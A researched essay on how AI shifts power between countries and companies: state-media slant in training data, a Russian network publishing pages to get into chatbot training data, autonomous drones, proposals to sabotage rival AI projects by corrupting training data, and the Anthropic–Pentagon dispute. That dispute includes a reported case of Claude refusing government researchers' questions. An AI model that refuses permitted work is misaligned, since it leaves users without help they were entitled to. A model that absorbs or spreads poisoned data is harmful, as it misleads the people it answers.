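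Small languages are more exposed to state media because they have less other text to dilute it. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) counted state-media pages in another large training collection. These made up 17.8% of the Uyghur text and 7.8% of the Belarusian, more than half of it from outlets under editorial control, compared with 0.2% of the Chinese. The Chinese figure counts only pages on the outlets' own sites, so it excludes the copies elsewhere that Waight and colleagues found.

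Since 2024 many independent publishers have tried to protect their work by blocking the programs that collect web pages for AI. Government-controlled outlets mostly have not blocked them, so the mix of pages collected has become worse. Among state-media pages in English, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Part of the rise is because America's foreign broadcasters were reclassified as controlled in 2025, but under the 2022 labels the share still rose from 33% to 82%. State media made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, so the effect on AI answers in English is probably small for most subjects.

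State media can also influence a chatbot's answers after training, when the chatbot searches the web before replying. In an experiment on territorial disputes, Li and colleagues gave models articles from one country's state media. The models' answers moved towards that country's claims, most strongly when the articles came from English-language outlets aimed at foreigners.

### Does the slant rub off on people?

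A biased AI answer has little effect unless people adopt it. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) tested whether people adopt AI suggestions, using 60 Indian and 58 American volunteers. Each wrote at least 50 words in English about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, plus an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Roughly half wrote without AI. The others saw GPT-4o's suggestions in grey text as they typed and could accept one with a single key.

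The suggestions saved both groups effort, but saved the Americans more. They also made the Indians' writing more like the Americans', in both topic and style. Some of the Indians described their own food and festivals as an outsider might. The experiment was small, lasted one session and tested only GPT-4o, which Tao and colleagues placed nearest to Finland. It did not measure whether anyone's taste or writing changed afterwards.

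### What could a country gain?

The simplest way for a country to gain influence could be to supply the AI models that other countries use. Chinese developers have overtaken American ones in downloads of open-weight models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that in the year to August 2025, Chinese developers had about 17% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models, and American developers had about 16%. Download counts are a poor guide to influence, because one copy may serve a million people or none.

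Actual use of Chinese models varies widely. A December 2025 study of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects software developers to many models, found that Chinese open-weight models handled about 13% of the text over the previous year and nearly 30% in their best weeks. Closed models, mostly American, handled the majority. Microsoft's 2025 estimates put the DeepSeek chatbot's market share at 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, all countries where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT. They also put DeepSeek usage in Africa at two to four times that in other regions.

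China may gain less influence from the use of its AI models abroad than usage figures would lead readers to expect. If Haslett and colleagues are right, these models mostly express Western moral attitudes, and they follow Beijing's line or stay silent on a limited set of political subjects. A Kenyan company that uses Qwen to sort invoices won't spread those attitudes or Beijing's line. But a student in Nairobi who asks Qwen about Tiananmen Square might get a worse answer than an American model would give.

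Another method is to publish material for AI models to learn from. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper about a European multilingual model, cites research on a Russian network of websites called Pravda, which published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to get into training data than to attract readers. An audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their responses.

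That audit focused on claims the network was already known to push, and some of its questions were deliberately leading. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, asked four chatbots a different set of questions and found disinformation in 5% of the responses and links to Pravda sites in 8%. The links appeared mostly in responses about obscure subjects that reliable outlets had hardly covered. A government that wants to influence chatbots' answers may therefore achieve more with a few hundred pages on a neglected topic than with a million on the war in Ukraine.

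Governments use AI to write propaganda. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which Americans read either articles from real foreign propaganda campaigns or articles GPT-3 wrote on the same themes. About 24% of people who read no article agreed with the claims, compared with 47% of those who read the originals and 44% of those who read GPT-3's versions. So even an old model could write persuasive propaganda, but the researchers gave people the articles, and the hard part for a real campaign is getting people to read them.

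In practice, covert influence campaigns that use AI have usually failed to find an audience. In May 2024 OpenAI described five covert operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel that had used its models to write posts, translate them and invent comments. It rated none of them above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. This is weak evidence about the most skilful operations, because OpenAI sees only the ones it catches and has a commercial interest in reassuring the public. It also doesn't settle whether AI can sway voters in an election, since domestic campaigns already have an audience.

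### Could smaller cultures benefit?

Cheap translation may help small countries more than large ones. Only a few governments could afford to broadcast in 40 languages, as the BBC World Service does, but a small public broadcaster can now translate its output into as many for very little. YouTube reported in 2025 that creators who added translated soundtracks to their videos got, on average, more than a quarter of their viewing time from people watching in a language other than the original. The same tools also make it cheaper for Hollywood studios to reach audiences in small countries such as Iceland.

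Local developers can also change a foreign model's slant. Czolgowski and Iyasele trained the Polish model further on the five groups whose views it matched worst, using fewer than 1,200 examples and less than 15 minutes on one graphics card. The mismatch fell by 16.8%, but older Chinese people replaced Americans as the groups it matched worst. Silma is a more striking case. A Saudi company built it by further training a small open-weight model from Google. On Buyl and colleagues' map of political outlooks, Silma sits at the far conservative-nationalist end, while Google's own Gemini is near the opposite end. Whoever trains a model last can evidently undo much of what the original developer put in.

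Several governments and public institutions have gone further and paid for models of their own. A publicly funded German research consortium built Teuken to reflect European values better than English-centred models do, and its answers in French and Spanish differed markedly from those of other models. Swiss public universities released Apertus in 2025 after training it on text in more than 1,000 languages. The Latvian company Tilde filtered Russian state propaganda out of the training text for its model, TildeOpen. Singapore's national programme built a 2025 version of SEA-LION, its model for South-East Asian languages, on Alibaba's Qwen. This saves money but makes the programme rely on a Chinese company's choices about the earlier training.

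Attracting users to a national model is harder than building one. Teuken has 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while Buyl and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o has about 200 billion. A German teenager with maths homework will probably choose the better tutor, whatever its values. National models may have more influence where a government can choose which model people use, such as in schools and public offices, or where no foreign company has built a model that works well in the local language.

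People may also resist what a model offers them. When the American soap opera *Dallas* spread around the world in the 1980s, many critics expected it to spread American values. Tamar Liebes and Elihu Katz watched it with groups of viewers from different communities in Israel and with Americans, and reported in *The Export of Meaning* (1990) that each group interpreted the story in light of its own concerns. Some saw it as proof that the rich are unhappy. But those viewers knew they were watching Texans, and people get no such signal when a model suggests how to end their sentence. The Indian volunteers could dismiss every suggestion by typing on, yet their writing still moved towards the Americans'.

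## Could autonomous weapons change which countries win wars?

Countries sometimes go to war when they can't outbid or persuade a rival. Malone gave autonomous weapons, which choose their own targets once activated, as a worrying example of how computers could shift power. The Turkish news outlet Anews explains that the person who launches one may not know exactly what, when or where it will strike.

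The definition includes some weapons with no modern AI, such as the Harpy, a drone Israel has sold since the 1990s that circles over an area and dives on enemy radars it detects. The definition excludes most of the drones in the news, because people choose their targets. It also excludes software that only suggests what to attack.

| System | Who chooses the target | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|
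| Remotely piloted drone | The pilot, watching a video link | Flies where the pilot steers it |
| Drone with AI guidance | The pilot, who locks the drone onto something | Steers itself for the last stretch |
| Target-recommending software | An officer, working from the software's suggestions | Sifts video, phone records and other data |
| Autonomous weapon | Software, within limits that people set before launch | Searches, selects and attacks |

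Autonomous and remotely piloted weapons sometimes differ only in their software. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, pointed out that the remotely piloted American MQ-9 Reaper would look the same from outside if an algorithm flew it. Footage of a strike therefore often doesn't show whether a person chose the target.

### What would an army gain?

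Most drones need at least one person each to fly them. Software that does the flying lets one person supervise several. Ukrainian companies already sell drones that largely fly themselves to and from the search area, and one firm, Ark Robotics, is developing a system for running thousands of drones and ground robots, according to Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове стават все по-автономни*. An army that needs only one operator for every five drones can use five times as many drones with the same number of operators, if it can pay for them. This should help rich countries with small populations most. Horowitz named Australia, Canada and many European countries, which often struggle to recruit soldiers.

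Autonomy also helps against jamming, in which a transmitter drowns out the radio link between pilot and drone. VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes an attack on warehouses where Russian drone operators seemed to be hiding, near the Russian-held village of Borysivka. Two Ukrainian pilots tried ordinary attack drones, and jamming brought both down. A third used a Bumblebee, a drone with AI guidance. He locked it onto a building, and it hit the wall despite losing contact on the way down. It is unclear whether the strike hurt anyone. Both armies also avoid jamming by flying drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, though the cable limits their range and can snag.

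Better guidance can also make each hit cheaper. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated in 2025 that drones with autonomous navigation hit their targets 70% to 80% of the time, compared with 10% to 20% for drones flown by hand. If an ordinary drone costs $500 and one with AI guidance costs $600, a hit costs about $3,300 with ordinary drones that succeed 15% of the time and $800 with guided drones that succeed 75% of the time. The prices are illustrative and Bondar's rates are field estimates, but at these prices the guidance would pay for itself if it raised the hit rate from 15% to 18%.

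The last gain is speed. On the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a Ukrainian drone, AI takes over for the final 500 metres, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). That takes 18 seconds at 100 km an hour. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes the drone, argues that machines decide in microseconds while human control takes minutes, hours or days, so a country that refuses to let AI decide will lose to one that doesn't. This is Schmookler's parable of the tribes applied to software, and Azhnyuk has a commercial interest in it. The argument is more convincing for shooting down an incoming missile, when a crew has no time to deliberate, than for attacking a tank parked in a wood, which will usually still be there two minutes later.

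### What has happened in Ukraine?

Ukraine and Russia have used AI-guided drones widely, but nobody has a reliable count. In Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026), the weapons specialist Amy McAuliffe writes that reports suggest AI-guided drones are a small percentage of the millions both sides have deployed. The Bumblebee drone had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by spring 2025, according to its maker's documents. Ukraine's defence ministry said in August 2026 that its units used more than 70 different AI and computer-vision systems to strike targets, and that it eventually wanted such abilities on every front-line drone. VTC News reports that drones under full human control still cause most casualties.

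In nearly all of these systems a person picks the target. The best evidence of a weapon that picks its own target comes from the Russian V2U drone. Ukrainian analysts who examined recovered V2Us found a small Nvidia computer built to run AI software. Versions from late 2025 had no external communications equipment, so no one could approve a strike after launch. But the drone could still have been flying to a place that someone entered before launch, so the wreckage is better evidence of what the V2U can do than of what it did on a particular flight.

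The Ukrainian claims are harder to check. *Lethal algorithms*, a shorter version of McAuliffe's article, reports a former defence minister's statement that a drone had selected targets in Crimea without any link to a pilot. Ukraine does not mass-produce that drone. Ukrainian forces also reportedly used autonomous quadcopters near Bakhmut, but other reports suggest that those followed a pre-written programme. *Без оператора і без зв’язку* (Шподарева, 2026) relays a New Scientist report that a battlefield test about two years earlier may have caused the first deaths from fully autonomous drones. The source was one developer, Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi.

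In July 2026 a Russian drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The operators had chosen the station, and the software chose the exact point to hit. Ukrainian defence ministry guidelines require a person to verify each target before the final approach. McAuliffe writes that Russia counts a weapon as under human control if people can set its limits or switch it off.

Some specialists think full autonomy would be a mistake even for purely military reasons. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, one says that a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own might develop a fault on the way and threaten friendly troops or civilians. He expects operators to guide drones to the right area for some years to come.

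### What about the Middle East and Sudan?

The best-documented use of AI in the Middle East is recommending targets. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 cited six Israeli intelligence officers who said a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. They said that officers often spent about 20 seconds checking each one, and that the army knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. At that rate, about 3,700 of the marked people would have been mistakes. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Even by the officers' account, Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, because a person approved each strike, though someone with 20 seconds can do little more than agree.

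The incident most often cited as an autonomous attack on people took place in Libya in 2020. A United Nations panel of experts reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones, which could attack without a data link to an operator, had pursued retreating fighters there. The panel didn't say whether the drones had killed anyone or were in autonomous mode at the time, and the manufacturer said the drones needed an operator to attack.

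In Sudan, the army has been at war with the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, since April 2023. Drones have transformed the war, but it is unclear whether autonomy has contributed. Drone strikes killed more than 1,100 people in the first half of 2026, according to UN data in The National's *UN demands immediate end to drone attacks in Sudan* (2026). The UN human rights office counted at least 306 more deaths in the first three weeks of October, including 139 from one strike on a lorry, according to 24 часа's *ООН осъди смъртоносната ескалация на атаките с дронове в Судан*. Neither count separates autonomous drones from piloted ones. The US Treasury said in December 2025 that Colombian ex-soldiers recruited for the RSF had served as drone pilots, so at least some of its drones needed people to fly them.

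### Which armies would gain most?

Horowitz, an American political scientist, argued that AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine than a weapon, because it can be used in almost every weapon, vehicle and office an army has. So its effect on the balance of power depends on how fast it spreads and how well each army reorganises to use it.

Michael Horowitz developed a theory of "adoption capacity" to explain who gains from military inventions, based on how much money an invention requires and how much it disrupts the armed forces that adopt it. The expense depends on the price of each unit and on whether private companies also develop the technology for civilian customers. The disruption is greatest when an invention threatens what a military thinks its job is or the people who run it. Britain's navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but its admirals had made their careers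 on battleships and saw carriers mainly as bases for planes that spotted targets. The American and Japanese navies used them as floating airfields and transformed naval warfare. The Soviet Union spent decades trying to copy them and failed.

Horowitz wrote that if military AI grew out of civilian products, it would spread quickly and no country would keep a lead for long. If the important uses instead needed secret research or vast computing power, the richest countries would pull further ahead. He also suggested that swarms of cheap robots could reverse armies' long preference for small numbers of expensive machines.

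Small drones have followed the first path. Azhnyuk used to make cameras that let people watch their pets from work, and Russia put a commercial company's computer into the V2U. Cheap weapons have returned in huge numbers, but humans still pilot most of them, so low prices brought them back before AI did. Swarms that coordinate themselves in battle are still largely at the planning stage.

Armies have also differed in how quickly they reorganised, as Horowitz expected. Ukraine created a separate branch for unmanned systems in 2024, and its drone makers take requests from soldiers by video call. In August 2023 the United States announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. It had delivered hundreds by the deadline, according to press reports.

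An army gains most from a new weapon when its enemy cannot counter it. In 2020 Azerbaijan used Turkish and Israeli drones, mostly under human control, to destroy much of Armenia's armour and air defence, and won a war over Nagorno-Karabakh in 44 days. Russia and Ukraine copy each other's drones within months, and neither has kept an advantage like Azerbaijan's.

### Do more weapons help the attacker or the defender?

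The contest formula implies that doubling both sides' forces changes nothing. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, then researchers at Oxford, questioned this kind of assumption by studying what happens as both sides invest more in a technology. They concluded that in some important cases growing investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

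Suppose a border has ten roads, each with room for only five units from each side to fight at once. If each side has four units, the defender can't watch every road, and the attacker drives down an empty one. If each side has 50, the defender can put five on every road, and the attacker can't outnumber them anywhere. A dug-in defender usually beats an equal force, so the border usually holds.

The same reasoning applies to hacking. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them equally hard. The attacker can use only flaws that the defender has missed.

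| Each side's chance of finding any given flaw | Flaws the attacker finds and the defender misses |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

AI that raised both sides' chances from 10% to 50% would make the program much easier to attack, while AI that raised them from 50% to 99% would make it nearly safe. The danger is greatest partway through, and its later fall is little help to a defender who has not yet passed the peak.

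On the ground, the drone war in Ukraine looks like the crowded end of this scale. The front moved slowly from 2023 to 2025, partly because drones could spot and hit almost any force that gathered to attack. Horowitz compares this to the machine gun, which helped attackers when only one side had it but, along with barbed wire, produced the trench stalemate of the First World War once both sides did. Behind the front, attackers still have the advantage because targets are too numerous and scattered to guard them all. More drones could therefore make it harder to conquer a country and easier to wreck its power stations. This is an inference from their argument, and it assumes that both sides keep up, since a defender who spends nothing extra would lose faster.

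The later stage may also never arrive in some fields. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a strong attacker's advantage in bioterrorism and in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. In the table, finding a flaw counts as fixing it, but a water company may have to shut down a pump to repair one.

### What are the arguments for and against such weapons?

The military case for autonomous weapons is partly humanitarian. Sending a machine first puts fewer soldiers at risk, and accurate guidance can hit a tank without hitting the house beside it. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued that robots might one day obey the laws of war better than people, because they don't panic or want revenge. People do break those laws with piloted drones. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that both sides in Sudan had committed serious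 violations through their drone operations, some amounting to war crimes, according to allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026).

Those laws require an army to tell civilians from fighters, to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and to take feasible precautions. Even the first requirement is hard for software to meet. Suppose a weapon judges correctly 95% of the time whether someone is a soldier. In an area with 980 soldiers and 20 civilians, it would pick out 931 soldiers and one civilian. In a town with 20 soldiers and 980 civilians, it would pick out 19 soldiers and 49 civilians. The same weapon could separate soldiers from civilians fairly well in a trench system but be indiscriminate in a town, so the rules on where people may use it matter as much as its accuracy.

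Accountability is another problem. Courts that try war crimes generally ask what the accused knew and intended, and a commander who launched a drone at a large area might truthfully say that nobody chose the family it killed. In principle, existing law already binds whoever launches the weapon, as defenders of these weapons point out, but proving a violation in court would require records from inside the weapon, which armies have little reason to share.

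Machines that react to each other could also escalate a clash before anyone understands it. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military technology, compares the danger to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped push the main US share index down by almost a tenth within minutes. Stock exchanges can halt trading when that happens, but rival navies have no shared way to halt a battle.

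The UN human rights office has warned that autonomous weapons could become increasingly available to armed groups and criminals. Horowitz argues that training an AI system takes a lot of computing power, but running a finished one takes far less, and software is easy to copy. An armed group that now hires foreign pilots would need fewer of them. Azhnyuk's response to such worries, that any tool since fire can do good or harm and people decide how to use it, is little help if those people belong to a militia. For now, no treaty specifically limits autonomous weapons, because governments meeting in Geneva in November 2026 put off the question of binding rules.

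### Could a lead in AI disarm a nuclear power?

Most of the world's strongest armies have nuclear weapons, which limit what drones can achieve against them. A country that can retaliate with them after a surprise attack is hard to conquer, even if it is losing at the front. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI company Scale AI, argued that superintelligence could remove this protection by speeding up every kind of military research. Superintelligence means AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work.

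Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of advantage. A country with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue others without neutralizing their nuclear weapons, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a rival's critical infrastructure. A country with a "strategic monopoly" could neutralize those weapons, perhaps by making the ocean "transparent" to find every submarine, locating every mobile launcher, or shooting down any missiles that survived its first strike. They compare a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the Spanish conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The comparison leaves out the many thousands of local allies and the smallpox epidemic that also helped Cortés.

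An attacker would need almost perfect success to disarm a nuclear rival. If the rival had 100 hidden launchers and the attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying them all would be 37%. At 99.9% each, it would be 90%, which still leaves a one in ten chance that at least one launcher survives and can retaliate. The rival can also build decoys or move its launchers more often. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the political scientist James Fearon argues even superintelligence would struggle against such countermeasures. They add that fear of a disarming strike, even if unfounded, could make governments quick to shoot in a crisis.

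### Would threats of sabotage keep the peace?

Hendrycks and colleagues expect that if any country makes a bid for an AI monopoly, its rivals will wreck the project before it succeeds. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction", in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return. They believe that MAIM already describes the position of the leading powers.

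Their proposed ladder of responses starts with spying. The next steps are hidden sabotage, such as corrupting the training data or making chips fail more often, and then open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them. Above those are missile strikes on the data centres and, at the top, threats to targets unrelated to AI. They compare the hidden sabotage to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. They doubt that any country could protect its data centres by building them underground, because construction would take three to five times as long and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get in.

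Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect this standoff to stay stable on its own. They say governments should tell one another which actions will bring which response, build large data centres far from cities, and keep chips away from reckless regimes. They also want governments to let rivals check that a data centre is running ordinary services and not training a dangerous model. Countries could use AI inspectors that report only whether a site is following the rules, so that no secrets leak. Hendrycks and colleagues see the standoff as a temporary way to gain time for such checks.

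Rendall and colleagues doubt that the threat is credible. Cyberattacks might not stop a project, and the leading AI countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. They find it hard to imagine either going to war over what looks like harmless research, especially while many officials regard superintelligence as science fiction. But they think a government might take the risk if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself, as the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also doubt that sabotage would work, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, thinks the idea needs changes before it could deter anyone.

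The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest on timing. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see. Under MAIM, a government must strike before the danger appears, based on its estimate of what is happening inside a rival's computers. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. A government may act too late if it waits for certainty, or start a war over a harmless system if it doesn't.

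Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence. The other side might win, which Americans who favour a race tend to underrate. The race might cause a war, perhaps over Taiwan and its chip factories. Or people might lose control of the AI, in which case neither country would win. Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that an American lead would reduce this last danger, because the United States could use part of its lead to make AI safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes China wouldn't attack first and that Washington would choose to use its lead that way.

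Hendrycks and colleagues also fear losing control, and they oppose an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, partly because they expect China to sabotage it. The two papers disagree mainly about what would restrain a country tempted to race. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on the threat of sabotage and think a treaty with no force behind it would fail. Rendall and colleagues see little public evidence that China is racing for superintelligence, and worry that American talk of a race could persuade it to start.

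## Is AI shifting power between companies and governments?

Papers on a race for superintelligence mostly discuss countries, but in the United States companies are building the technology. They own the data centres, employ the researchers and sell the results to anyone who pays, including the armed forces. Governments have bought weapons from private companies for centuries, but a shipyard that builds nuclear submarines has only one customer, while an AI company can lose its government's business and still have millions of other customers.

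### Are AI companies powers in their own right?

Ian Bremmer, an American political scientist and founder of the consultancy Eurasia Group, thinks technology companies are becoming a new kind of power. In a 2021 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, quoted by The Living Library, he wrote that states had been the main actors in world affairs for nearly 400 years and that a handful of large technology companies now rivalled them for influence. His *What is a technopolar world?* describes a world in which influence depends on control over data, servers and algorithms instead of territory or armies. He thinks this shift is only partly complete.

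Ian Bremmer gives the example of Crimea in GZERO Media's *Technopolar world*. In 2022 Ukraine asked Elon Musk's company SpaceX to extend its Starlink satellite internet service to the waters off Russian-occupied Crimea, so that sea drones could attack Russian warships there. Musk refused. Bremmer asks whether one billionaire should make life-and-death decisions for 44 million Ukrainians. In 2023 the Pentagon signed a contract to pay for Starlink in Ukraine, which gave the US government more say over the service.

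Bremmer's summary of the essay, in GZERO Media's *Why governments vs Big Tech is the wrong question*, lists three possible futures. Companies might replace governments as the main authorities of a global digital order. Governments might take back control of a cyberspace split along national lines. Or the age of dominant states might end, with technology firms leading whatever replaced it. His 2025 follow-up is subtitled "The Frightening Fusion of Tech Power and State Power", so by then he seems to have worried at least as much about companies and governments merging their power as about them fighting over it.

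Sceptics reply that states still control law, force and public money. The sociologist Max Weber defined the state by its monopoly on the legitimate use of force, and no AI company has a court or a prison. World Politics Review's *Big Tech Won't Run the World*, a reply to Bremmer, notes that people often call corporations "colossal" beside smaller countries. Such claims often compare a company's market value with a country's GDP. This makes the company look larger, because market value is what investors will pay today for all its future profits, while GDP is what a country produces in one year. It is fairer to compare what each side can spend. According to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, the AI company Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, the most that any listing had raised. The US federal government spends that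 much in about four days.

The British East India Company is an example for both sides of this debate. It had its own army and collected taxes (Singh and Reuel, *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, 2025), but the British government took over its Indian territories in 1858, after a rebellion that the company could not put down alone.

### Four ways companies and states affect each other

Singh and Reuel of Stanford University think that treating the relationship between companies and governments as a fight leaves out half of it, because each also strengthens the other. They sort interactions by which side acts and whether the other side gains or loses power. For each combination, the table gives the case they studied and a newer one from 2026.

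| Who acts, with what effect | Case in the paper | Case from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| State strengthens company | The Trump administration cuts AI rules and backs Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in data centres | The Pentagon gives work that Anthropic's AI used to do to rivals such as OpenAI |
| State constrains company | The European Union passes laws on online platforms and AI | The European Commission gains power to fine developers of general-purpose AI |
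| Company strengthens state | DeepSeek's models serve Chinese government offices and surveillance systems | Anthropic's AI supports American operations in the Iran war |
| Company undermines state | Russian operatives use Meta's platforms to interfere in US elections | Anthropic refuses to allow two military uses of its AI |

Anthropic appears as both a help and a hindrance to the same government within a few weeks, which supports the paper's claim that these relationships aren't purely hostile. Putting its refusal in the bottom row reflects the Pentagon's view. Anthropic would say that a company takes no power from the state by choosing what to sell.

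The framework can't show which side is gaining overall because, as Singh and Reuel acknowledge, it has no measure of power. Their Meta case is also an awkward example, because Russian operatives did the interfering and the paper leaves open whether Meta was more than a neutral go-between. Meta's platforms also carried dissent inside Russia until the government banned Facebook and Instagram in 2022. The ban fits the sceptics' view better than Bremmer's, because a state was able to impose it on a company with billions of users.

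When a company and a state strengthen each other, others may lose. If a firm supplies a Chinese ministry with better surveillance software, both gain at the expense of the people the ministry watches.

### How did Anthropic and the Pentagon fall out?

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) finds that the department did not treat these limits as a security risk at the time.

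That autumn the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its platform for giving staff AI tools, and told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to the country's defence, but that today's AI was too unreliable to run them. He objected to "lawful" as the standard for surveillance because he thought the law had not caught up with AI. The US government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a full picture of anyone's life.

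The Pentagon's case was about who controls military operations. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over them. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said the company's leaders had told him the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a usage limit. If so, an officer might have to call the company during a battle. The judge in California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the usage limits.

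Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February 2026 and gave them until 5 pm on 27 February to accept. If they refused, he would declare the company a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of the department and stop the department's partners from working with it. Or he might force Anthropic to supply Claude without limits by invoking the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Amodei refused and pointed out that one threat treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

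Anthropic had much less leverage. It could refuse to supply Claude on the department's terms, but it offered to help the department move to another supplier. It couldn't shut down the models the department already had, see what staff asked them, or use technical means to enforce its limits, which existed only in a contract.

At 3:47 pm on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that relied on it up to six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Anthropic a new draft of the contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

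### What did the courts decide?

The Pentagon had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the ban during the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the prospect of courts managing how the military gets its AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

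In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law at issue defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a sensitive system. Before the ruling, the government had dropped its main technical argument, that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery. Lin found that the government had violated the constitutional right to free speech by punishing Anthropic for criticising it publicly, and had not given the company a proper chance to respond beforehand. She said the department remained free to choose another supplier.

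The Washington court ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Because the Act covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", the majority held that the government did not need to show hostile intent, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The majority also reasoned that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company never touched the model again.

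Two incidents supported the majority's view, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at a government agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would break its terms. The California order covers what appear to be the same incidents and gives them much less weight. The agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. An unnamed executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation, but Anthropic's chief executive then told the department that the company had no objection. In Washington, the dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the 2018 law required malicious intent as well.

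Together the rulings leave a narrower ban than the one Hegseth announced. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts, but a permanent injunction from the California court blocks the wider measures. Contractors don't have to remove Anthropic's products unless a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged them to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects a rehearing, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in late November. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *“Definitely”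 A Supply Chain Risk*). He reasoned that the department's suppliers make weapons, and a product they can't use for weapons is a risk to them.

National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that, under the ruling, the government could use the 2018 law against any American supplier whose restrictions get in the way of its operations. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, seventeen former national security officials told the court that developers would stop adding safeguards if each one could get them blacklisted.

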